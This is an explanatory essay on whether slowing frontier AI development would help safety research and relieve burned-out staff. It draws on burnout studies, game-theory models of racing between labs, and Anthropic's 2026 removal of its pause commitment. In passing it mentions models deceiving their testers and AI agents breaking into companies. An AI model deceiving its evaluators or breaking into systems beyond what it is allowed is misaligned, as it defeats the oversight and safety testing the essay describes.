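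They give the 2012 paper that began the deep learning boom as an example. It combined several techniques for recognising objects in photographs without testing which of them mattered, and several later proved unnecessary. But the results were so good, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile.

Lipton and Steinhardt note that the paper introducing Adam, a popular method for training models, contained an incorrect proof. Chen and colleagues mention that the paper later won an award for its lasting contribution. A journal could have improved the mathematics by holding the paper back until somebody fixed the proof, but the method was valuable without a correct proof.

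High standards may also keep out strange ideas that turn out to be right. In economics, a single paper can take years to publish. When one person has a new idea, someone else can carefully work out why it succeeds.

Lipton and Steinhardt reply that good practice often takes only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that researchers who can't meet the standards should share their ideas anyway. Their reply is convincing about checking, but it doesn't justify a process that takes years, and their paper doesn't propose one.

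Long delays would hurt junior researchers most. A professor with a permanent job can wait two years for a journal's decision, but a student on a five-year doctorate might reach the job market with only one or two accepted papers. Employers would first need to change how they judge candidates. Some universities already ask candidates for their best three papers, which makes a fourth much less valuable. If more universities did this, students could slow down without falling behind, whereas a slower journal would leave them competing for fewer publication slots.

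Findings about AI also go out of date quickly. Chen and colleagues complain that the roughly seven months between submission and presentation can already be too long. A study of how this year's models deceive their testers would be much less useful if it were published after developers had replaced those models.

### Would this slow frontier development?

Slower academic publishing could have only a small effect on frontier AI development. A company does not need a reviewer's approval to train or sell a model, and the leading companies are publishing less and less. They can read most academic work as soon as it goes online, and under Bengio's model authors would still post drafts immediately, so a new method would reach them just as early.

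To slow the companies, academics would have to withhold useful methods or stop looking for them. This might delay some advances. In 2023, for example, a largely Stanford-based team published direct preference optimization, a simpler way to train models on people's preferences. But companies could already do this another way, and they have their own researchers and far more computing power than universities.

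Better papers might even speed up capability work. Lipton and Steinhardt hoped that clearer writing would "accelerate the pace of research", and knowing which part of a method works helps companies as much as anyone else.

Safety research depends more on open publication, because outsiders need to see a test before they can find its flaws. In the timing model used earlier, a long delay in publishing safety papers would increase *S*, the time safety work needs, and leave *C*, the time until a dangerous capability arrives, almost unchanged. Better checking without that delay could reduce *S*, because fewer teams would build on wrong results. Safety would therefore benefit most if researchers wrote fewer papers, checked them more carefully, and still put them online as soon as they were ready.

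## Would slower development relieve the people who do the work?

Slower development would probably relieve some of the people who build and test AI, but only if their employers also expected less work from them each week. No published study appears to have measured burnout at an AI company before and after it slowed down, so most of the evidence comes from other kinds of work.

The answer also depends on why someone is worn out. The table gives a rough judgement for five common causes.

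| Cause | Would slower development remove it? | What else could help |
|---|---|---|
| Long hours | Only if employers also cut the weekly workload | Limits on hours, more staff |
| Deadlines tied to releases | Often, if testers get the extra time | More testers, earlier access to models |
| Rivalry for rank | No, unless people have less to win | A limit on hours that covers all the rivals |
| Moral distress | Sometimes, when the pace is what troubles people | A say in which projects they work on |
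| AI tools that produce work faster than people can review it | Not while people go on using the same tools | More reviewers, limits on how much AI output a team accepts |

### Hours and rivalry

A slowdown doesn't by itself shorten anyone's work week. Suppose a researcher plans to reach some goal by working 80 hours a week for three years, and a slowdown stretches the schedule to four and a half years. If the researcher keeps working 80-hour weeks, their total hours rise by half. To keep the total the same, they would have to cut back to about 53 hours a week, though that would also leave them far more time to recover.

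Even if development slows, rivalry among researchers may keep their working week from getting shorter. They compete to lead the next model, to get credit for a result, or to earn a bigger pay package. If they all work longer to get ahead of one another, none of them gains rank.

For example, suppose two researchers want to lead the same project, and each values the job as much as 160 hours of free time. Each one's chance of getting it equals their share of the total overtime. If one works 40 hours of overtime, the other does best by also working 40. Each then has an even chance of getting the job. That chance is worth 80 hours to each of them, so after subtracting the 40 hours of overtime, each is 40 hours ahead.

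If both stopped at 20 hours, each would still have an even chance and would be 60 ahead. But if one then went back to 40, that person would have a two-thirds chance and be about 67 ahead. Neither can cut back alone without giving the other an advantage.

More generally, if *n* equally able rivals compete for a prize worth *V* and each hour of overtime costs them *c*, each will work

*V*(*n* − 1) / (*cn*²)

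hours of overtime. The speed of AI progress does not appear in this formula, so slowing down changes people's overtime only if it changes what they can win. If the number of projects dropped from four a year to two and each job was still worth 160, annual overtime would halve from 160 hours to 80. But if the jobs became twice as valuable because there were fewer of them, the total would stay at 160.

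It isn't clear that a slowdown would reduce the pressure at an AI company, since each release may well matter more to everyone's career if releases are rarer. But it might ease the worry about missing out. Nathan Lambert, the Olmo developer, thinks people are reluctant to rest because the chance to work at the cutting edge is disappearing. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that even engineers with a great deal of company stock often ask what would happen if their luck changed. If researchers expected frontier work to last another ten years, missing a month would matter less to them, though those whose wealth depends on rapid growth might worry more.

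### What happens when a release is late?

The video game industry is a useful test of whether later release dates reduce overwork. Studios often postpone releases, and many go through "crunch", a period of intense overtime before a game is finished.

In October 2019 the Californian studio Naughty Dog postponed *The Last of Us Part II* from February to May 2020. The game's director, Neil Druckmann, said this was partly to relieve stress on the team, according to *Naughty Dog utilized crunch for The Last of Us II despite delay* (Desatoff, 2020). Reporting the following March suggested that the delay had done little to reduce crunch. Most departments had been working extra hours since the end of 2018. Developers said managers wanted to keep up the momentum, and one said that anyone who thought the extension was meant to lighten the workload was wrong. Some staff still welcomed the extra months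 because they feared the game would have been a mess in February.

The Polish studio CD Projekt Red had promised to be "more humane" to its staff while making *Cyberpunk 2077*, then delayed the game until September 2020. Asked whether the team would still have to crunch, joint chief executive Adam Kiciński answered, "To some degree, yes—to be honest", Motherboard reported. The studio paid for overtime, as Polish law required, but this did not prevent the extra hours.

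Kotaku wrote that delays lead to more crunch with very few exceptions, but nobody appears to have counted. Journalists also have more reason to report a delay that exhausts a team than one that lets it rest. The two cases show that a delay can prolong overwork even when managers say they want to reduce it, but not how often this happens.

When a game is delayed, its developers easily fill the extra time with improvements, because a game can always be a little better. They also spend longer under the pressure of an approaching launch. Both are true of AI models too. But a studio usually delays a game because it is behind, so the team already has a backlog. A planned AI slowdown could set later dates from the start, before a backlog builds up. An AI company that postpones a nearly finished model because of a problem in testing is in a situation much closer to that of the game studios.

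Such a pause may also move the work to different people and exhaust the safety staff it was supposed to help, unless the company assigns others to help them. Suppose a company stops training for eight weeks to make security repairs that need 12,000 hours of skilled work. If its 20 security and safety staff do all of it, they must each work 75 hours a week while the people who normally train models have little to do. If the company moves 20 of those people to the repairs and each is half as productive as a specialist, all 40 can work 50 hours a week and still finish on time.

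### OpenAI's week off

OpenAI gave most of its staff a week off at the start of July 2025. Some had been working up to 80 hours a week, according to The Decoder's *After Meta's recruiting push, OpenAI tries to retain talent*, which draws on internal messages that WIRED obtained. Adam Goldberg, a product manager, said the company had planned the break and wanted to stop everything at once so that nobody felt left out. Firstpost reported that executives were due to keep working.

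The break came while Meta was offering OpenAI's researchers very large sums to leave. On 28 June Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. Another executive warned that Meta knew about the week off and would use it to press people into quick decisions while they were on their own. Chen also criticised the company's focus on product cycles and called the contest with Meta a "side quest" compared with the main goal of building artificial general intelligence.

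Gizmodo's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button* describes the break as a strategic retreat, not a wellness initiative, and suggests that it was meant to get people away from recruiters. That is speculation, and it fits poorly with the executive's warning that the break would make people easier to recruit. The hours and Goldberg's explanation make ordinary rest at least as plausible a reason, though the company could have had both reasons.

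OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company was reviewing pay across its whole research organisation. The Decoder (2025) reported that by late August at least two researchers had left Meta for OpenAI after less than a month. The companies were competing hard for people, but these events do not show whether the week off helped anyone recover. OpenAI does not appear to have published figures on hours or burnout before and after the break.

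Five months later, on 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" and called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also delayed work on advertising and AI agents. Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat* adds that the company planned daily calls, temporary transfers between teams, and a new reasoning model the following week. Because OpenAI slowed some projects to speed up another, the delays gave its staff little reason to expect a rest.

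Goldberg still had a good reason for closing everything at once. Someone who takes a holiday alone may return to hundreds of messages and find that a colleague has taken over their project. Neither happens if the whole company stops, so the break removes rivalry between colleagues for a week, even though people at other companies go on working.

### AI tools and the people who check their output

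AI tools can wear people out by producing more work than they can comfortably check. The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a mid-sized business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a one-year goal of doubling the number of code changes each engineer completed. Colleagues normally check such changes before the company adopts them.

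| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share of changes that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
| Share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Days a month on which a developer was active | 14.1 | 15.2 |
| Share of activity outside normal hours | 7% | 11% |

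Output per active developer rose 2.09-fold. The company's total number of changes more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so there were about twice as many changes per reviewer. But people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, so the number each reviewer examined probably rose less, perhaps by 60%.

The company coped partly by having people check less. A typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise, so He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They caution that this measure misses some defects and problems that build up slowly. On a safety team, approving a change without really examining it could be a serious mistake.

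The study is good evidence that AI tools put pressure on reviewers, but it does not measure burnout, so it is weak evidence that those reviewers became ill or exhausted. Longer working time explained only a small part of the extra output, with additional working days accounting for at most a fifth. Developers were not assigned the tools at random, so the tools' exact effect is uncertain. The study's more cautious estimate is that using AI raised a developer's output by about 46%, well short of the doubling in the raw figures.

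Open-source AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement, and the median gap in review rates between those and AI-assisted changes was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%. It had been only about 50% in early 2024, before the researchers could detect AI in any of the changes, so AI explains only part of the low rate.

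The Berkeley study by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye found that people using AI worked faster and later, and it suggests why tools that save time can still be tiring. Its evidence includes 40 interviews (Fortune, 2026). The employer offered AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them, according to ITPro. People would write code by hand while an AI wrote another version, run several AI agents at once, or return to jobs they had put off for months. They often took on the extra work without being asked, so a manager who stopped demanding more would not necessarily solve the problem.

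If companies stopped training new models, all these tools would stay in use. The load might even keep growing, because He and colleagues linked most of the increase in output to how much each developer had already used AI. They could not separate this effect from improvements in the models, so nobody knows how long the growth would continue with today's models alone. A slowdown that also limited how much AI a company uses in its own research would help reviewers more directly, by giving them less to review.

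### Moral distress

Whether a slowdown would relieve a person's moral distress depends on what troubles them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the race towards self-improving AI, objected partly to the pace. A credible slowdown across all the companies might have addressed some of his concerns. It would not have settled the dispute at Google DeepMind over military use of the company's models, because the military could still use models that were developed more slowly.

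If one company slowed down, some of its employees might feel relieved that they were no longer contributing to a race. Others might feel worse, fearing that a less careful rival would take the lead. A two-month delay would give little comfort to anyone who thinks safety work needs another ten years. The delay itself might distress an employee who believes AI will soon cure diseases.

No study appears to have measured these effects, and people who resign probably don't represent those who stay. Still, shorter hours and better pay can't remove this kind of strain if the job itself conflicts with someone's values, while a slowdown would at least change one of the things people object to.

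### Remedies that leave AI's pace alone

The best evidence is for limits on working time. In July 2025 Fan, Schor and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* of 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. Each organisation first reorganised its work to be more efficient, then tried a four-day week for six months without cutting pay. The researchers surveyed staff before and after, and compared the results with those from 12 companies that did not change their hours.

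In a trial of a four-day workweek, burnout fell from 2.83 to 2.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, and job satisfaction rose from 7.07 to 7.59 on a scale of 0 to 10, The Jerusalem Post reports. Mental and physical health also improved, and the control companies did not show the same pattern. *Large-scale trial finds four-day workweek improves employee well-being and physical health* (Dolan, 2025) reports that better sleep and a stronger sense of being able to do the job largely explained the benefits.

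The Fiji Times' *‘How we think about the future’* reports that the four-day week cut average working time from 39 hours a week to just over 34. A full one-fifth cut would have left about 31 hours. Burnout fell noticeably even though people worked only about five fewer hours a week.

Workers' stress fell when they moved to a four-day week, Fan told Scientific American for *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. She had worried that they would rush to fit the same work into fewer days and end up worse off. The result matters for AI companies because it suggests that an employer can sometimes shorten the week without first reducing its ambitions.

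But the organisations in the trials chose to take part, and employees who knew they were testing a popular idea may have rated their wellbeing generously. The trials also can't separate the effect of shorter hours from that of reorganising the work beforehand. Almost nobody in them started with hours as long as those at the frontier labs. If someone working 80 hours a week cut their hours by the same proportion, they would still work about 70. The trials are good evidence that shorter hours reduce burnout in ordinary organisations, but not of how a frontier lab with shorter hours would perform against its competitors.

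Unlike a slowdown, a limit that covers a whole team can also end a rat race. In the earlier example, both researchers would be better off if their employer capped overtime at 20 hours. The cap would have to include work at home, or they would compete there. They would still compete with researchers at other companies unless the law set the same limit for everyone.

Hiring more people helps when they can learn the work quickly. The software company in He and colleagues' study would have needed about twice as many reviewers to return the load per reviewer to its original level. New hires can struggle to fill the gap when experienced people leave first, as happened at Naughty Dog. Of the 20 designers below lead level who had worked on *Uncharted 4*, 14 had gone. The studio replaced many of them with less experienced people, who could need two or three times as long for a task that took an experienced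 designer two hours.

Protected leave gives people time to recover, provided that someone else does their work or the work can wait. Otherwise they return to a backlog. Counselling can help people who are already ill, including those at AISI, and a manager can offer it within days, but it can't give a tester another week before a launch.

Employers could start all four measures without slowing AI. If they haven't tried them, it is hard to argue that exhaustion alone requires slower development. Some of the measures do slow the work, though. A lab that cut its core team from 80 hours a week to 50 and couldn't hire enough skilled people would probably build models more slowly, accepting a modest slowdown for its staff's sake.

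### When would a slower pace add something?

Slowing development helps most when work arrives faster than the available people can do it and their employer can't change that. Testers at AISI are the clearest example. Suppose five companies each release two major models a year, and one specialist team needs six weeks to test each model. The team would have 60 weeks of testing to do in a 52-week year, even if nobody took leave. Rules about leave or hours can't make that fit unless the team skips some tests.

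If all five companies slowed by a factor of 1.5, the team would have about 40 weeks of testing a year and 12 weeks for holidays, training and better test design. The companies would also have to spread their releases through the year, because even six or seven models would overwhelm the team if they arrived in the same two months. A second team would solve the problem too, so slowing matters most where skilled testers are scarce.

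The companies could easily waste this benefit. If each model became more complicated and took nine weeks to test instead of six, the team would be back to 60 weeks of work. A slowdown meant to relieve testers would need to guarantee them a minimum time to test each model and let them delay the launch if they needed longer.

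## Why is it hard for one company to slow down alone?

A company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages of the delay, while its rivals can keep building the technology it was worried about. This makes racing tempting but not inevitable. Whether companies race depends largely on how badly a disaster would hurt the winner and on whether the companies trust one another.

Suppose two companies each choose whether to slow down or race. The table shows how good each outcome is for one of them, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about. The other company faces the same choice.

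| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 3 | 1 |
| Company races | 4 | 2 |

Suppose two rival companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If one slows, the other gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if one races, the other gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up with 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by slowing together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Even a company that was certain its rival would slow could gain by racing, so trust doesn't solve the problem.

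Now suppose that a company racing alone might well cause a disaster that hurts it too, which lowers its payoff from 4 to 2.5. Once both companies have slowed down, neither has a reason to go back to racing, because its payoff would drop from 3 to 2.5. But if both are racing, neither has a reason to slow down alone, because its payoff would still drop from 2 to 1.

In this second game, a company's better choice depends on how much it trusts its rival to slow. If it thinks the rival will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 1 + 2*q* on average and racing is worth 2 + 0.5*q*, so slowing is better when *q* is more than two thirds.

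Slowing down is harder when a company has more rivals. Suppose it has five, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, and the slowdown fails if even one of them races. The chance that all five slow down is 59%, so the company should race.

### Is it really an arms race?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, compared three games in which each of two players owns ten units of wealth and can spend one unit on building something powerful. She argued that it is far from obvious that AI companies are playing the first of these games, as people often assume.

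In the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the "suicide race", everyone loses everything if anybody builds. In the third game, if anybody builds, there is a 50% chance that everyone loses everything, and otherwise the outcome is the same as in the arms race.

| Payoff to one player | Neither builds | It builds alone | The other builds alone | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
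| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of disaster | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

A player's best choice is always to build in the arms race, never to build in the suicide race, and to copy the other player in the third game.

With these numbers, holding back together becomes stable once the chance of disaster passes 45%. Grace made the numbers up, and she points out that human extinction would be a far greater loss than ten times the cost of the research. If each player lost 100 units in a disaster instead of ten, the threshold would fall to about 8%, just under the median estimate of 10% in AI Impacts' latest survey.

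But a bigger disaster gives a player no extra reason to hold back if the other is already building. In Grace's game, the danger is the same whether one player builds or both do, so joining in adds no risk. Joining in remains the better choice unless disaster is more than 90% likely. The AI companies of 2026 are already building, so the game supports slowing down together much more strongly than slowing down first. Grace accepts that holding back may make little sense against someone who will race anyway, but she thinks it is promising when combined with talking to them.

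Some of her friends objected that even a slim hope could justify racing, because the winner might shape the whole future and a rival's values could be worse. She built a spreadsheet to examine their argument. In it, each player divides its effort between safety and capability, and some of its safety work also helps the other player.

In one of Grace's examples, AI built without enough safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival works only on capability. A player who works only on safety gives up a 50% chance of winning, but Grace found that this was still the best choice. Half of the player's safety work carries over to the rival, and the player is better off if the rival wins with some safety work than if the player wins without any.

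This result depends on rivals using the safety work and on a company being able to do it while behind them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), however, argues that responsible developers who paused while others moved forward would lose their ability to do safety research. That is plausible for research that needs the newest models, but less so for security or monitoring.

Other critics doubted that anybody could slow the race, whatever the payoffs. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected regulation to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies. For example, US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, even though strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have also largely avoided genetically modifying humans, without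 any explicit agreement between them. These examples show that societies sometimes resist economic pressure, but AI companies have already invested heavily and have rivals close behind.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, worried that if DeepMind and Anthropic both backed off, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. Grace thinks even a year or two of delay could be very valuable, because researchers would use the time, public opinion can change quickly, and governments that couldn't cooperate before might be able to by then.

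Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, disagrees with her more fundamentally. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he doesn't treat the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right, reassuring companies about one another's intentions would not be enough to stop them racing.

### How teams trade safety for speed

Companies have options between racing and slowing down. They can cut a week of testing, then another, without ever deciding to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of gradual competition.

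In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

Skill decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by skimping on precautions when *μ* is small. The last parameter, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds losing. It ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, to 1, where the team considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

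Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all the teams choose the same safety level *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*μ*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those victories are now more dangerous, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, at

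*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or at total safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, so it rises with the number of teams and with their enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. The table uses their formulas with *μ* = 1, which means the strongest possible team has just enough of an advantage to be completely safe without falling behind the weakest.

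| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams reduces the risk in every case. Knowing teams' capabilities increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. But when teams are less hostile, knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

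More teams usually increase the danger too, but they can also reduce it. Suppose skill matters six times as much, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. The chance of disaster is then about 2% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI developers were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores and can try one another's products, so the last column is probably more realistic. They could hide their progress, but Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

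When every company knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, which is how much its rivals would mind losing to it, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to take bigger risks to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2. If enmity fell to 0.4, the same lead would allow a level of 0.5.

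The percentages are not forecasts, because the teams in the model race only once and know exactly how much danger each cut adds. A real company that underestimated the danger would probably cut more.

### The same race in working hours

People can get stuck in this kind of race as well. The two researchers in the earlier example worked extra hours because they wanted the same job. Such races can also arise because employers can't easily see who their best workers are, as the economist George Akerlof described in 1976. In his example, workers on each assembly line share the value of what the line produces. Able workers choose a faster line than they would like, to avoid sharing with less able ones.

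*Rat Race Redux* (Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor, 1996) applied the idea to large law firms. The partners in a firm share its income, so each wants new partners who are inclined to work very hard. The partners can't observe this inclination directly, so they judge young lawyers partly by their billable hours. The young lawyers respond by working inefficiently long hours.

For example, suppose every lawyer values promotion at 60 points, and each hour of weekly overtime is a burden of 1 point to a keen lawyer and 2 points to a reluctant one. If 20 hours of overtime were enough for promotion, the reluctant lawyer would work them too, accepting a burden of 40 points for a promotion valued at 60. Imitating the keen lawyer stops being worthwhile only at 30 hours, when the burden reaches 60 points. The keen lawyer must then work 30 hours even if the clients need only 10, and the other 20 serve only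 to distinguish the keen lawyer from the reluctant one.

Landers and colleagues found support for the theory in data they collected from two large firms. This is evidence that such races happen, but two firms can't show how common they are, even among lawyers. In *Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets*, Barlevy and Neal consider the existing theories incomplete. Many professional firms also make people leave if they aren't promoted, and Barlevy and Neal developed a model to explain both this practice and the long hours.

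No study appears to have tested either theory at an AI company. The conditions look similar, though, because research talent is hard to judge and a manager can easily see who is in the office on a Saturday. During a slowdown, managers would still need to distinguish stronger researchers from weaker ones.

A cap on hours can end such a race within one company, but no company can impose a cap on its rivals.

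### Money, staff and distrust in 2026

Investors give the frontier companies strong reasons not to slow down. In September 2026 Reporter.gr, a Greek news site drawing on Reuters, reported that Anthropic was preparing for the largest stock market listing in history, which could value it at $2 trillion. OpenAI needed money for the computing power its next models would require. Each new ability can help a company justify its next round of funding, so investors may see a delay as losing the lead even when a safety team considers it prudent.

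The problem resembles the one at the law firms. Investors can't easily judge whether a company's research is sound, but they can see when it releases a better model. A company may therefore release models quickly partly to impress investors, even if its customers would happily wait.

Computing costs add to the pressure because a company may have to pay for its chips whether it uses them or not. Suppose a company has committed to spend $24 billion a year on computing and uses half of it for training. A two-month pause in training would leave $2 billion worth of computing idle. The company could reduce the loss by using the chips for safety experiments or to serve customers, so the cost of a pause depends on how easily it can move the chips to other work.

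People who want to work on the most advanced models may leave a company that stops building them, and Meta's offers to OpenAI's researchers in 2025 showed how quickly a rival could try to take a company's staff. But a company known for caution might also attract people like Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic because he thought it was racing. Nobody appears to have measured which effect is larger.

Some employees at OpenAI and Anthropic wanted their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down. According to Reporter.gr, deep distrust between Sam Altman and Dario Amodei was an obstacle. In the game where a company that races alone gets a payoff of 2.5, that distrust could be enough to keep both companies racing even if both chief executives would rather slow down.

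More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that summer urging Washington to back an international way of slowing AI. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios put the share of the US stock market tied to hopes for AI at roughly 40%, so a slowdown could also hurt many people outside the industry.

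Companies can also use competition as an excuse. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, said technology companies had a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. His example was OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Competition explains why a company might not want to be the only one audited, but it is a poor reason to oppose a rule that would also cover its rivals. A company could have other objections, such as having to follow different rules in each state.

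### Would China pause?

US officials often reject a slowdown because of China. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead in AI.

Competition with China is a much weaker argument against a pause by one company than against a pause by the whole American industry, because the other American companies would still be competing. If Anthropic stopped, its most immediate worry would be competition from OpenAI.

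Bessent's remark also combines a prediction about China with a judgement about the stakes. He gave no evidence for the prediction in the remarks Axios quotes. If his judgement means that losing to China would be as bad as an AI disaster, it corresponds to an enmity of 1, the highest level that Armstrong and colleagues considered. Teams in their model cut safety the most at that level.

Scott Alexander, a blogger whose objections Grace discusses, made a more careful version of the argument. He worried that campaigners would mostly slow the United States and its more cautious companies, leaving the future to developers elsewhere or to the most reckless ones. This is a problem for public pressure and voluntary pledges, which affect only those who listen.

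Grace answered that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down. She also thinks different countries tend to become cautious about similar things. For instance, Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited human babies' genes. That example suggests China can restrain its own scientists, but gene-edited babies offer a government far less military or economic power than advanced AI does.

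Predicting that a rival will never pause can also help make it true. If American officials say China will never pause and Chinese officials say the same about the United States, each has less reason to expect restraint from the other. In the game that requires two-thirds confidence, both would then race, and their predictions would appear correct.

### How large are the leads?

A company that is well ahead can slow down for a while without falling behind. Suppose it leads by six months and its rivals keep up their pace. They catch up in six months if it stops completely, in 12 if it works at half speed, and in 18 if it works at two-thirds speed. In each case it gains six extra months for safety work, which is the most its lead allows.

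A six-month lead is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, so the leading company would have to choose carefully when to slow down. Waiting would give its researchers more advanced models to study, but a competitor might catch up first.

There is little good evidence on how large developers' leads are. Axios reports that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are narrowing the gap between China and the American companies, but it gives no figure. In April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies. These events suggest that any lead Anthropic had in hacking was more likely months than years, though they aren't a fair comparison of the two developers' models.

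Public releases are also a poor guide to a company's progress, because companies keep some of their best models to themselves. Five days after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said that a more powerful, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' most famous open problems. Before that announcement, a rival deciding whether to slow down would have had to guess how far ahead OpenAI was.

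### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic decided that it could no longer promise to slow down alone. The company first published its safety policy in 2023, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would pause.

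*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included exceptions. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. The version of 24 February 2026 removed the promise to pause but kept the existing safeguards.

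The main reason Anthropic (2026) gave in its announcement was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it wrote, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also gave three other reasons.

- It often could not tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and by the time a longer laboratory study was finished, more powerful models were available.
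- The political climate had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and government action on AI safety had been slow.
- Some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. For example, a report by the research organisation RAND concluded that the highest level of security for model files was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

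Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year. He thought the old policy would soon have required a level of security that Anthropic could reach only by pausing, perhaps for several years, or by restricting its models so much that the effect would be similar. Because the evidence of danger was still unclear, he expected outsiders to see a pause as a false alarm. He accepted that pausing to warn people might one day be the best option.

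According to Williams and Freund, the old policy also gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that can dramatically speed up research. The first is when Anthropic has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it could make a strong case that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had that lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong safety case. It would then delay until it matched them.

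Under these conditions, the company slows down when it is far ahead or when everyone else is careful, but it can rarely be sure of either. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and lower them if competitors didn't follow. For future safeguards, it now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted the newer approach, each could wait for the others and none would slow down, even if all of them wanted to.

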